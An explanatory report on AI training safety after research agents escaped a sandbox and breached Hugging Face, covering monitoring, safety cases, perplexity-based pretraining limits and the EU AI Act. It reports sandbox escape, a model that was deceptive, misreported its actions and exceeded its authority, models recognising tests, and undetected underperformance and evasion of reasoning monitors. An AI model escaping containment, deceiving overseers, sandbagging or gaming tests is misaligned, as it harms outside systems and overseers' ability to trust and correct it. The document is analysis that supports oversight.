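OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had then taken the full 30 minutes to check the alert and 35 seconds to stop the work, the agents would have lost access to the models about an hour after escaping.

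The replay is good evidence that the old system missed something detectable, though the new monitors benefited from hindsight. The margin was also comfortable partly because the agents took more than a day to get from the sandbox to Hugging Face. A faster model would leave less time, and a delay like the one in September could use up all of that time.

### Three stages from research to release

In November, OpenAI described safety reviews at three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

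OpenAI now considers frontier training responsible only without live internet access. It isolates research models in restricted sandboxes and in virtual machines, which separate a workload from the underlying computer, and puts a network boundary around the whole cluster. Teams of its strongest models continually test this isolation by trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI also evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can recognise unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat.

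Reviews between stages would not have been enough to prevent the July breach, because it happened within the research stage. A more relevant rule, introduced with Control Room, is that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research workload in which a model acts as an agent. This covers evaluations like ExploitGym as well as training runs, whether or not OpenAI ever plans to release the model.

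It is unclear how demanding these approved cases are. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and did not claim it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Six weeks later, it was requiring an approved safety case for everyday research jobs. The company may have made rapid progress, or it may now use "safety case" for the simpler documentation it described in September as a step towards a real one.

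| Measure | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stronger isolation, with no live internet access during frontier training | In force, according to OpenAI |
| Monitoring of all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations | In force, according to OpenAI |
| Control Room | In force for research on frontier models, with an extension to other research planned for November |
| An approved safety case for research workloads with agents | Required by OpenAI, to an unclear standard |
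| Safety reviews before internal and external deployment | In force, according to OpenAI |
| Written dissents, approval by three senior leaders, limits on test recognition, unalterable transcripts and public incident reports | Recommended in the September guidelines; how fully OpenAI follows them is unclear |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | An aspiration |
| A framework that codifies the practices | Promised in September |

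### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of OpenAI acting on poor alignment results was its cancellation of the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. In passages that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and worse at staying within its authority. Jain said it was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

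The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a product. But it came less than a month after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the company could skip a version without leaving its customers with an old model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as a normal business decision, since users would not have liked the model.

It is weaker evidence about control over training, because OpenAI found the problem after it had trained the model, and GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models affected by the September pause. The company hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. A safety case for that run would need to explain why the new training should not produce the same deception and overreach, and how staff would notice in time if it did.

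### Whether small runs predict large ones

In August, OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence before it started its largest one. Smaller runs are a reasonable way to find broken tasks, test monitors and check that a stop order works, but they are much less reliable for predicting what a model will learn from more training. A tendency that is too rare to notice in a short run may become common if a longer run keeps rewarding it, and new abilities may allow new kinds of misbehaviour.

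OpenAI has encountered this problem. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company suspended access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. GPT-6.1 Astra is another warning, because good results for one model did not carry over to its successor.

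OpenAI accepts much of this. It says its safety cases cannot yet match those of aviation because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. It responds by continuing to collect evidence during training and relying on several layers of protection, so that a wrong prediction need not lead to harm. It also regards its experience with the long-running model as support for iterative deployment, which means releasing or using models gradually and learning from the results.

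Learning from experience can cause harm, though, and the people harmed vary by stage. In internal use, the company mostly exposes its own systems to unexpected behavior. A model that escapes during training may harm outsiders who gain nothing from what the developer learns. A developer could reduce the danger by approving a run only up to the next checkpoint and renewing the safety case there. Shorter intervals leave the developer less to predict but require it to interrupt expensive training more often for testing.

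### Whether a model behaves the same when it recognises a test

A good test result is also weak evidence if the model detects that it is being tested. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and resigned in the autumn, warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use (The Straits Times, *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*).

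Test results could be misleading if a model recognises some of the tests. Suppose that it misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.5 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, they will measure 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. In this simple case, the measured rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of tests that the model fails to recognise.

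OpenAI proposed thresholds on test recognition for this reason. If a developer refused to proceed when a model recognised more than 20 per cent of its tests, the true rate in this example could be at most 1.25 times the measured one. The bound holds only if the developer measures recognition correctly, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI's classifiers can help because they use the model's internal activity as well as its written output, although nobody has shown publicly that they detect test recognition reliably.

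OpenAI's other reply is that it relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training, which should protect outsiders even if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test. This approach is sound, but it does not remove the problem completely, because OpenAI tests its containment by asking its strongest models to break out. The results are reassuring only if those models try as hard as they can, and Astra's ability to underperform undetected puts that in doubt.

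### The developer as author and judge

Under the guidelines, OpenAI decides what its safety case must cover, produces most of the evidence and judges whether the argument succeeds. The three senior leaders who approve a run may disagree, but they all work for a company that loses money when training stops. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is further from daily commercial pressure and can oversee these decisions.

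Robinson's criticism suggests that independence alone would not be enough. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to bring in such expertise and to plan slowly, with redundant safeguards, so that an ordinary human mistake could not cause a disaster. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of his critique "substantial and correct" and agreed that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents.

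A safety case needs such expertise because an inexperienced team can produce a well-organised document that overlooks an obvious way the system could fail. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safe autonomy and law at the University of York, also call for rethinking the foundations of frontier AI safety cases. But even an excellent safety engineer would have no established method for showing that a model will behave well when nobody is watching, since alignment is, in Robinson's view, an unsolved scientific problem.

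Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the July incident, published *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) three days before OpenAI released its guidelines. She argued that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI were too imprecise to verify. There were no settled ways to measure the danger, she wrote, and a model might score well on alignment tests because its training had taught it to game them. She thought companies and outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence, so that rivals could copy methods that worked, scientists outside the industry could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators did good work.

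A safety case could address part of Cotra's complaint, because the developer has to turn a vague assurance into specific claims, but only if outsiders could read the case and its evidence. OpenAI's guidelines include public disclosure after misalignment incidents, which is useful but comes too late for anyone to object to the run. Cotra accepts that companies will need to withhold some confidential information, so any published safety case would probably be incomplete.

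On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first work covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as describing this work as "complementing our safety cases". The assessors can see checkpoints, source code and training data when an assessment needs them. This access could expose errors in a safety case, but it does not let the assessors veto a run.

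Critics also disagree about what a safety case for training should have to prove. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes on the September incident, objected that OpenAI seemed to treat reinforcement learning as something that must happen, with incidents to be minimised. He thought a company should train only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems, a standard that makes the escape of 20 September a failure even if it harmed nobody. Thezvi would tolerate some expected damage if OpenAI could afford to pay for it and did pay, but not if the possible damage had no limit. To continue training after such an escape, a company would therefore also have to show how much damage the next one might do.

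## A proposed limit on pretraining, measured by perplexity

To renew its safety assessment partway through a training run, a company needs a measure it can take before the model is finished. OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure for pretraining in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go beyond until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then agree on the next limit.

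### How to calculate the score

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To measure its log-perplexity, a developer takes text that the model has not trained on and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The developer then averages the natural logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

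Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first of them. Researchers also call L the cross-entropy loss. A lower L is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have an L of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power L.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "really", 0.8 to "like" and 0.25 to "chocolate", the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39. Their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.77. The perplexity is the exponential of this average, about 2.2, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

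Developers can calculate perplexity at any checkpoint without connecting the model to tools or getting it to stop refusing requests. They can also use earlier runs to estimate the score a new run will reach. They could therefore stop training just short of a limit, whereas with a test for a dangerous ability, they may learn that a model has crossed a threshold only after it has.

### OpenAI's figures

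OpenAI had not published its scores before. It measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most to judge pretraining progress. Raschka reads the published values as natural logarithms, which makes the unit nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The probabilities below are geometric means based on that reading.

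| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" in mathematics |
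| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, which he cannot yet name |

Small differences between the scores add up over a long text. On a typical passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 has a total loss 23 nats lower than a model at 0.99, so it gives the correct passage a probability about 10 billion times higher.

thezvi points out that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although the models were almost three years apart. Scores started improving (falling) again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the recent fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. It gives automation a smaller part, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

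### Why Pachocki wants a limit soon

OpenAI had tested its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a score of about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. In a comment quoted by thezvi, his colleague Boaz Barak described a feedback loop in which clever ideas produce models with lower scores, and those models are better at having clever ideas. Pachocki expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

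He also expects models to recognise tests more often as they approach 0.68–0.70, which would make alignment audits less reliable. Perplexity should be less vulnerable to this problem because it comes directly from the model's predictions, and a model has much less opportunity to hold back on purpose during pretraining than after it has learned to pursue goals.

The comparison with mathematics is suggestive but not strong evidence about AI research. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments, which take time and computing power however good the ideas are. Thezvi questions whether the lower score caused the jump in mathematical ability, since many things about the models were improving at once. *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim et al., 2026) gives some independent support for a link between prediction and ability. Changes to training designed to lower the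 loss on held-out text also improved results on separate benchmarks by 9 per cent. This supports using the score as a general indicator, but does not show that a particular score brings a particular ability.

### Perplexity compared with computation

The simplest alternative is to limit raw computation, the number of arithmetic operations in a run. Companies can estimate it before they start, and lawmakers have used it in legal thresholds. But a company that finds better methods can get a stronger model from fewer operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less pretraining computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration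 seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

Effective compute accounts for better methods, but a company has to estimate how much computation each improvement saves. One way is to compare how much the old and new methods need to reach the same loss, so the estimate may depend on perplexity anyway. An outsider with the model and the test text could check a perplexity score more easily than estimates about algorithms.

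OpenAI's 2023 framework scheduled tests after each twofold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic's earlier policies after each fourfold increase. Suppose a run ends with ten times the effective compute of the last model the company tested, takes 100 days and adds effective compute at a steady rate. A twofold interval requires three interim tests, at 2, 4 and 8 times the earlier level, on days 20, 40 and 80. A fourfold interval requires only one, on day 40, because the next would be due at 16 times. The company would then train for another 60 days before testing the finished model.

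Pachocki's limit would determine when a company stops pretraining, but the company could also use perplexity to set these intervals between tests. If it tested after every fall of 0.02 between 0.76 and 0.68, it would run three interim tests, at 0.74, 0.72 and 0.70, and a fourth at the end.

| Trigger | When a company can read it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | Before and throughout a run | Does not reflect better algorithms or data |
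| Effective compute | Before and throughout a run, as an estimate | Depends on the company's view of its own improvements |
| Perplexity | At any checkpoint in pretraining | Depends on the test text and tokeniser, and does not reflect gains from later training |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | At a checkpoint, after elicitation | Take much more work, and may not cover a new danger |

However, equal steps in perplexity do not represent equal progress. Some tokens in any text are unpredictable, so no model can go below a certain floor, and Pachocki concedes that nobody knows where it is. An improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of a model's avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but less than a third if it were 0.50. Pachocki expects progress on the score to look slower near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. Developers would therefore need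 to set later limits closer together, without knowing exactly how close.

### Scores from different companies

A common limit requires scores that are comparable across companies. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026), a blogger, objected that scores vary with the test data and the tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. He is right about the metric as OpenAI reports it. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of code equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. The model whose tokeniser divides the code into 250 tokens scores 0.80 nats per token, while the one whose tokeniser divides it into 200 scores 1.00.

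A fairly simple solution to this part of the problem is to report bits per byte, as Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the original text, so both models in the example would score about 0.29. Changing the unit would not settle every doubt about OpenAI's own series. Thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worried that the way OpenAI measured the scores had distorted the shape of its graph. Thezvi doubts that it did, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

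Agreeing on the test text is harder. OpenAI's code is a sensible choice for OpenAI, but Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what those models trained on. It could also be a poor guide to a rival's model that had trained on less code. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem with a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from each of 546 domains, instead of from one mixed collection. Developers could set a limit on a broad set like this, though they would still have to decide how much weight to give each domain.

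A limit would also give companies a reason to score badly. A developer that wanted to continue training could leave out data resembling the test text, so that its model's perplexity on that text stayed above the limit while the model improved at everything else. An independent tester could make this harder by keeping the test text secret and changing it from time to time, but the changes would make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

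Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokeniser. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the dataset a special case, so the result is weak evidence of how easily OpenAI could arrange the same comparison with Anthropic or Google.

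Thezvi thought companies should publish their scores even if they can't be compared across companies, since the most important information at first is how quickly each company's own models are improving. This is a good argument for transparency, but a shared limit requires comparable scores. If each company measured on different text, a promise to stop at 0.70 would mean something different for each company.

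### Gains that come after pretraining

Perplexity reflects only part of a model's development. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. thezvi argues that almost all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have done little to slow almost three years of progress.

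*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had similarly criticized AI laws for assuming that companies would build stronger models by scaling up pretraining, when companies were turning to methods such as having models reason at the time of use. Perplexity is a better measure of pretraining than computation, but a limit based on perplexity relies on the same assumption.

Pachocki answers that pretraining creates abilities that later methods draw out. If so, a limit on pretraining would eventually restrict what reinforcement learning could achieve. That may be true in the long run, but the GPT-4 period suggests that companies can draw a great deal of ability out of a model whose score has hardly changed.

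A pretraining limit would also have done little about the July breach of Hugging Face, since the agents had learned some of the relevant behaviour in reinforcement learning. A company could keep a model's pretraining score within the limit, train it further to be persistent and cooperative, and connect it to a poorly isolated network. Pachocki proposes basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", but he does not name the other measurements, which would have to cover this risk.

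### What a score says about danger

Developers could not predict a model's dangerous abilities from its score, even if scores were perfectly comparable. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would emerge at which score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, wrote in a reply quoted by thezvi that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it.

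O'Shei would prefer to test checkpoints in isolated environments, to see whether a model can complete tasks, respect limits on its access and behave safely. He wrote that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do when someone gives it an API key, a credential for using another service. Tests like his give much better evidence about known dangers. But Pachocki is worried about abilities that companies may not be testing for, and a general measure can prompt caution before anyone has designed the right test. The two approaches work best together, with a company using falls in perplexity to decide when to repeat the slower tests.

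A low average log-perplexity can also hide serious mistakes. If a model gives the correct token a probability of only 1 in 1,000, that token contributes 6.9 nats, but averaged over 10,000 tokens it adds less than 0.001 to the score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of language models, if a model is confident and correct on a long enough input, there is another input that it gets wrong with a log-perplexity close to zero. Experiments confirmed the effect in a small model trained for the study and in Google's Gemma 3 4B, using the task of copying strings of binary digits.

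KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) attributes that preprint to Google DeepMind researchers. The preprint appeared in January, ten months before Pachocki's proposal, and is about using perplexity to choose between models. It does not refute the claim that models with lower scores tend to be more capable. It casts more doubt on the claim that a model with a low score is reliable, but Pachocki does not make that claim.

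### What the proposal leaves open

According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki has not proposed a number for the first limit or a date for it to take effect. If developers agreed on 0.70 using OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI would be 0.06 away from the limit and Microsoft 0.119, judging by their respective scores of 0.76 and 0.819. Microsoft could keep catching up after OpenAI had to stop, so OpenAI would give up some of its lead. A company that had secretly gone further than its rivals would have a reason to argue for a looser limit.

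The milestone is also vague. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. This is a sensible priority because OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But a company could build a new monitor without showing that it works well enough. A usable milestone would have to specify, for example, what share of attempted sabotage the monitor must catch, how many false alarms it may raise, and how testers will make sure the model is really trying to evade it.

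According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters reported that the proposal does not specify who would verify that developers had reached the milestone. Someone would also have to check the perplexity scores, which would require access to unreleased checkpoints. The post includes no penalty for a company that passes the limit. Altman said discussing perplexity could contribute to the safety standards companies had promised to develop under the White House accord.

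### How researchers and rivals responded

Many of the outside researchers thezvi quotes were more enthusiastic about the disclosure than about the limit. Tenobrus praised OpenAI for publishing so much valuable data but was unsure that perplexity was the right metric for pacing. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around in many possible schemes for pacing development, and she hoped other companies would publish their scores.

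Microsoft was the first large rival to do so. Suleyman supported OpenAI's transparency and said Microsoft would share its progress on a common evaluation set, but he did not commit the company to stopping at any score.

Anthropic and Google had apparently not published comparable scores by early December. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI suspected, without inside knowledge, that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contained such scores. He argued that the public needed to know how close Anthropic was to AI that could rapidly improve itself, and that OpenAI's decision to publish showed the figures could not be very commercially sensitive. But OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that the disclosure gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

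Thezvi suggested that Anthropic might be silent for legal reasons. The company had recently sold shares to the public, and rules would restrict what it could say until 14 December. It might also face questions about why its prospectus did not include the figures. He added that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of capability to perplexity, but had not named a specific alternative metric. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its call to pace the frontier did not describe its own timelines for developing or releasing models.

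## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union already has a legal threshold for large training runs, based on computation rather than perplexity. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act is binding, but companies may choose whether to sign its companion code of practice. Both cover a model's development as well as its release, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to a model that its developer never puts on the European market, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

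### When the duties begin

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

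Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. The total is cumulative, so a model that stays below the threshold in pretraining can cross it during reinforcement learning.

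Article 52 gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after the company learns that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that companies allocate computing power before they train, so they should estimate the total before starting the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the company must track its computation in case the total rises.

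In the notification, the company must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was calculated. This gives the regulator early notice of a large run, but the company does not have to describe its safeguards or wait for approval. The notification reliably covers only one of the items that Belfield proposed companies disclose before training, the amount of computation.

A company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption, because a model with good safeguards still has the dangerous abilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. This lets it include a model that is unusually capable for the computation used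 to train it.

Once a model is in this class, Article 55 requires its provider to

- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave,
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, its placement on the market or its use,
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The word "development" in the second duty could cover accidents in training, depending on when a model's life begins. The European Commission considers that it begins at the start of the large pretraining run and includes everything the company does to the model afterwards, such as reinforcement learning, but not the smaller experimental runs beforehand. The company has to assess risks continuously throughout the model's life, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before important decisions.

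On this reading, the Act requires more during training than most of the companies' own frameworks do. It does not require a finished assessment before a run starts, because the duty begins with the run. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Who signed the code

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can meet its Article 55 duties. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta declined to sign.

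Meta, which did not sign the code, has the same legal duties as the signatories but must show in some other way that it meets them. Signing does not prove compliance, and the code has no penalties of its own. To fine a signatory that ignored the code, the Commission would have to establish a breach of the Act.

### What a signatory does during development

A signatory first writes a safety framework, much like the voluntary ones. It must define tiers of risk, justify how much risk it will accept, and describe the protections it would need at each tier. It must also forecast when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to continue development.

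A company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to start a run that will cross the threshold. It has until 15 March to notify the Commission and, if it does so on the last day, until 12 April to finish its framework. It can start the run on 1 March, so it could train for six weeks without a framework. The large developers already have frameworks, so this gap mainly affects newcomers.

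During development, the signatory runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses and justifies in its framework. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by time, training computation, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation the model can use when it runs, or its "affordances", roughly the tools and permissions available to it. A company could therefore test a model in training whenever the model gets a new tool or network connection. None of the schedules that METR compared in 2025 included such a trigger.

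But the company could choose to rely on time alone. In the governance document it wrote to satisfy the code, OpenAI says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", a phrase that sets no schedule. That document is a public summary, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is entitled to an unredacted copy of the full framework within five business days of its completion.

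If a lighter test gives a worrying result, the signatory has to investigate further and may need to carry out a full assessment. In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. It may continue to develop, use or supply the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, which amounts to a conditional halt in development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar rule, but only for models at its Critical level. The code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, and again later if circumstances change enough. A company whose lighter tests found nothing worrying would not have to carry one out during training.

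### Reports, security and incidents

A signatory must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office before it places a model on the market. The report describes the model, the assessment and the protections, and gives the company's reasons for releasing it. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. Because the report is required only for market placement, a company that only trains and studies a model never has to write one.

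The security commitment applies much earlier. Signatories have to protect unreleased weights from outside attackers and their own staff throughout a model's life. The code also treats a model that tries to copy out its own weights as an insider threat, and includes sandboxes among the protections. This is useful, but a sandbox that stops a model from exporting its weights, which are very large files, might still let it send the short commands needed to attack another company, as in the July breach.

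The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's staff connected their models with the Hugging Face breach on 19–20 July, so if the code covered the research model, a first report was due by about 25 July. The Financial Express reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their incidents, but that does not establish whether either company met a deadline.

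Signatories must also learn from near misses, which is close to what thezvi wanted from OpenAI's own guidelines. A company may have to reassess its framework after a serious incident or near miss, even one involving someone else's model, if that model is similar to its own and the event suggests that the company's own risks are unacceptable. The July breach may therefore have given every signatory a reason to review its framework.

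### A research model that never reaches the European market

Suppose a company trains a model in the United States with more than 10²⁵ operations and lets only a few of its researchers use it. Where it trains the model makes no difference, because the Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The dispute is over whether a model must be on the market, or at least on its way there, before the duties apply.

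The case for a narrow reading rests on the Act's definitions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that a model kept in the laboratory creates no duties under the Act, however capable it is.

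The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before market entry, but not testing under real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. The exception for real-world testing was presumably meant for planned trials. OpenAI's test reached the real world, although OpenAI had intended it to stay in a sealed environment.

The narrow reading fits less well with the rest of the Act. Companies may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and Article 55 names development as a source of risk. These provisions would make little sense if the Act did not apply to any model until its release. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that they concern models a company is preparing to sell, but the duties during training would then depend on the company's intentions, which may change and are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI had to correct its first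 description of the research model on this point.

An unreleased model can fall within the law in other ways. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might meet this test, but a prototype that a few researchers are studying probably would not.

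The Commission regards everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. If a research model comes from the same pretraining run as a product on sale in Europe, the company's duties for that product arguably extend to the research model.

| Model | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| In training for release in the EU | Covered from the start of the large pretraining run, according to the Commission's guidelines |
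| Research version of a model already on the EU market | Arguably covered, if both come from the same large pretraining run |
| Internal model that is essential to a product for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU | Covered, according to the guidelines |
| Separate research model that stays in the laboratory | Probably not covered |
| The same research model after it escapes and affects the EU market | Covered, according to a Commission official; disputed by lawyers |

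The official's position in the last row became public in October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The outlet suggests that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

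Even if a court agreed with the official, a company would have no duty under the Act to assess its sandbox before a test, and would acquire duties only once the sandbox had failed. The Commission could then demand an incident report and corrective measures, but it is unclear which earlier duty the company would have broken. The prospect of an investigation might still make companies more careful. But the guidelines' broad interpretation of a model's lifecycle is more useful for preventing accidents than the official's, because it applies duties to the training itself.

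The Act may apply more clearly to part of the July case. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity of OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the European market, the company's duties under the Act continued throughout the model's life, including during internal tests.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, and require a company to correct a breach or reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act does not require a company to wait for the Commission's permission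 at any stage.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. Companies have a transition period for models they put on the market before August 2025.

The threat of losing access to the European market does little to deter a developer that never meant to sell the model. A fine would be more effective, since the Commission calculates it from the company's total revenue. But the Hugging Face breach happened about three weeks before the power to impose fines took effect, so OpenAI would have good grounds to contest a penalty for it. The Commission would have a stronger case over a later accident or a refusal to provide information now.

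### The first requests for information

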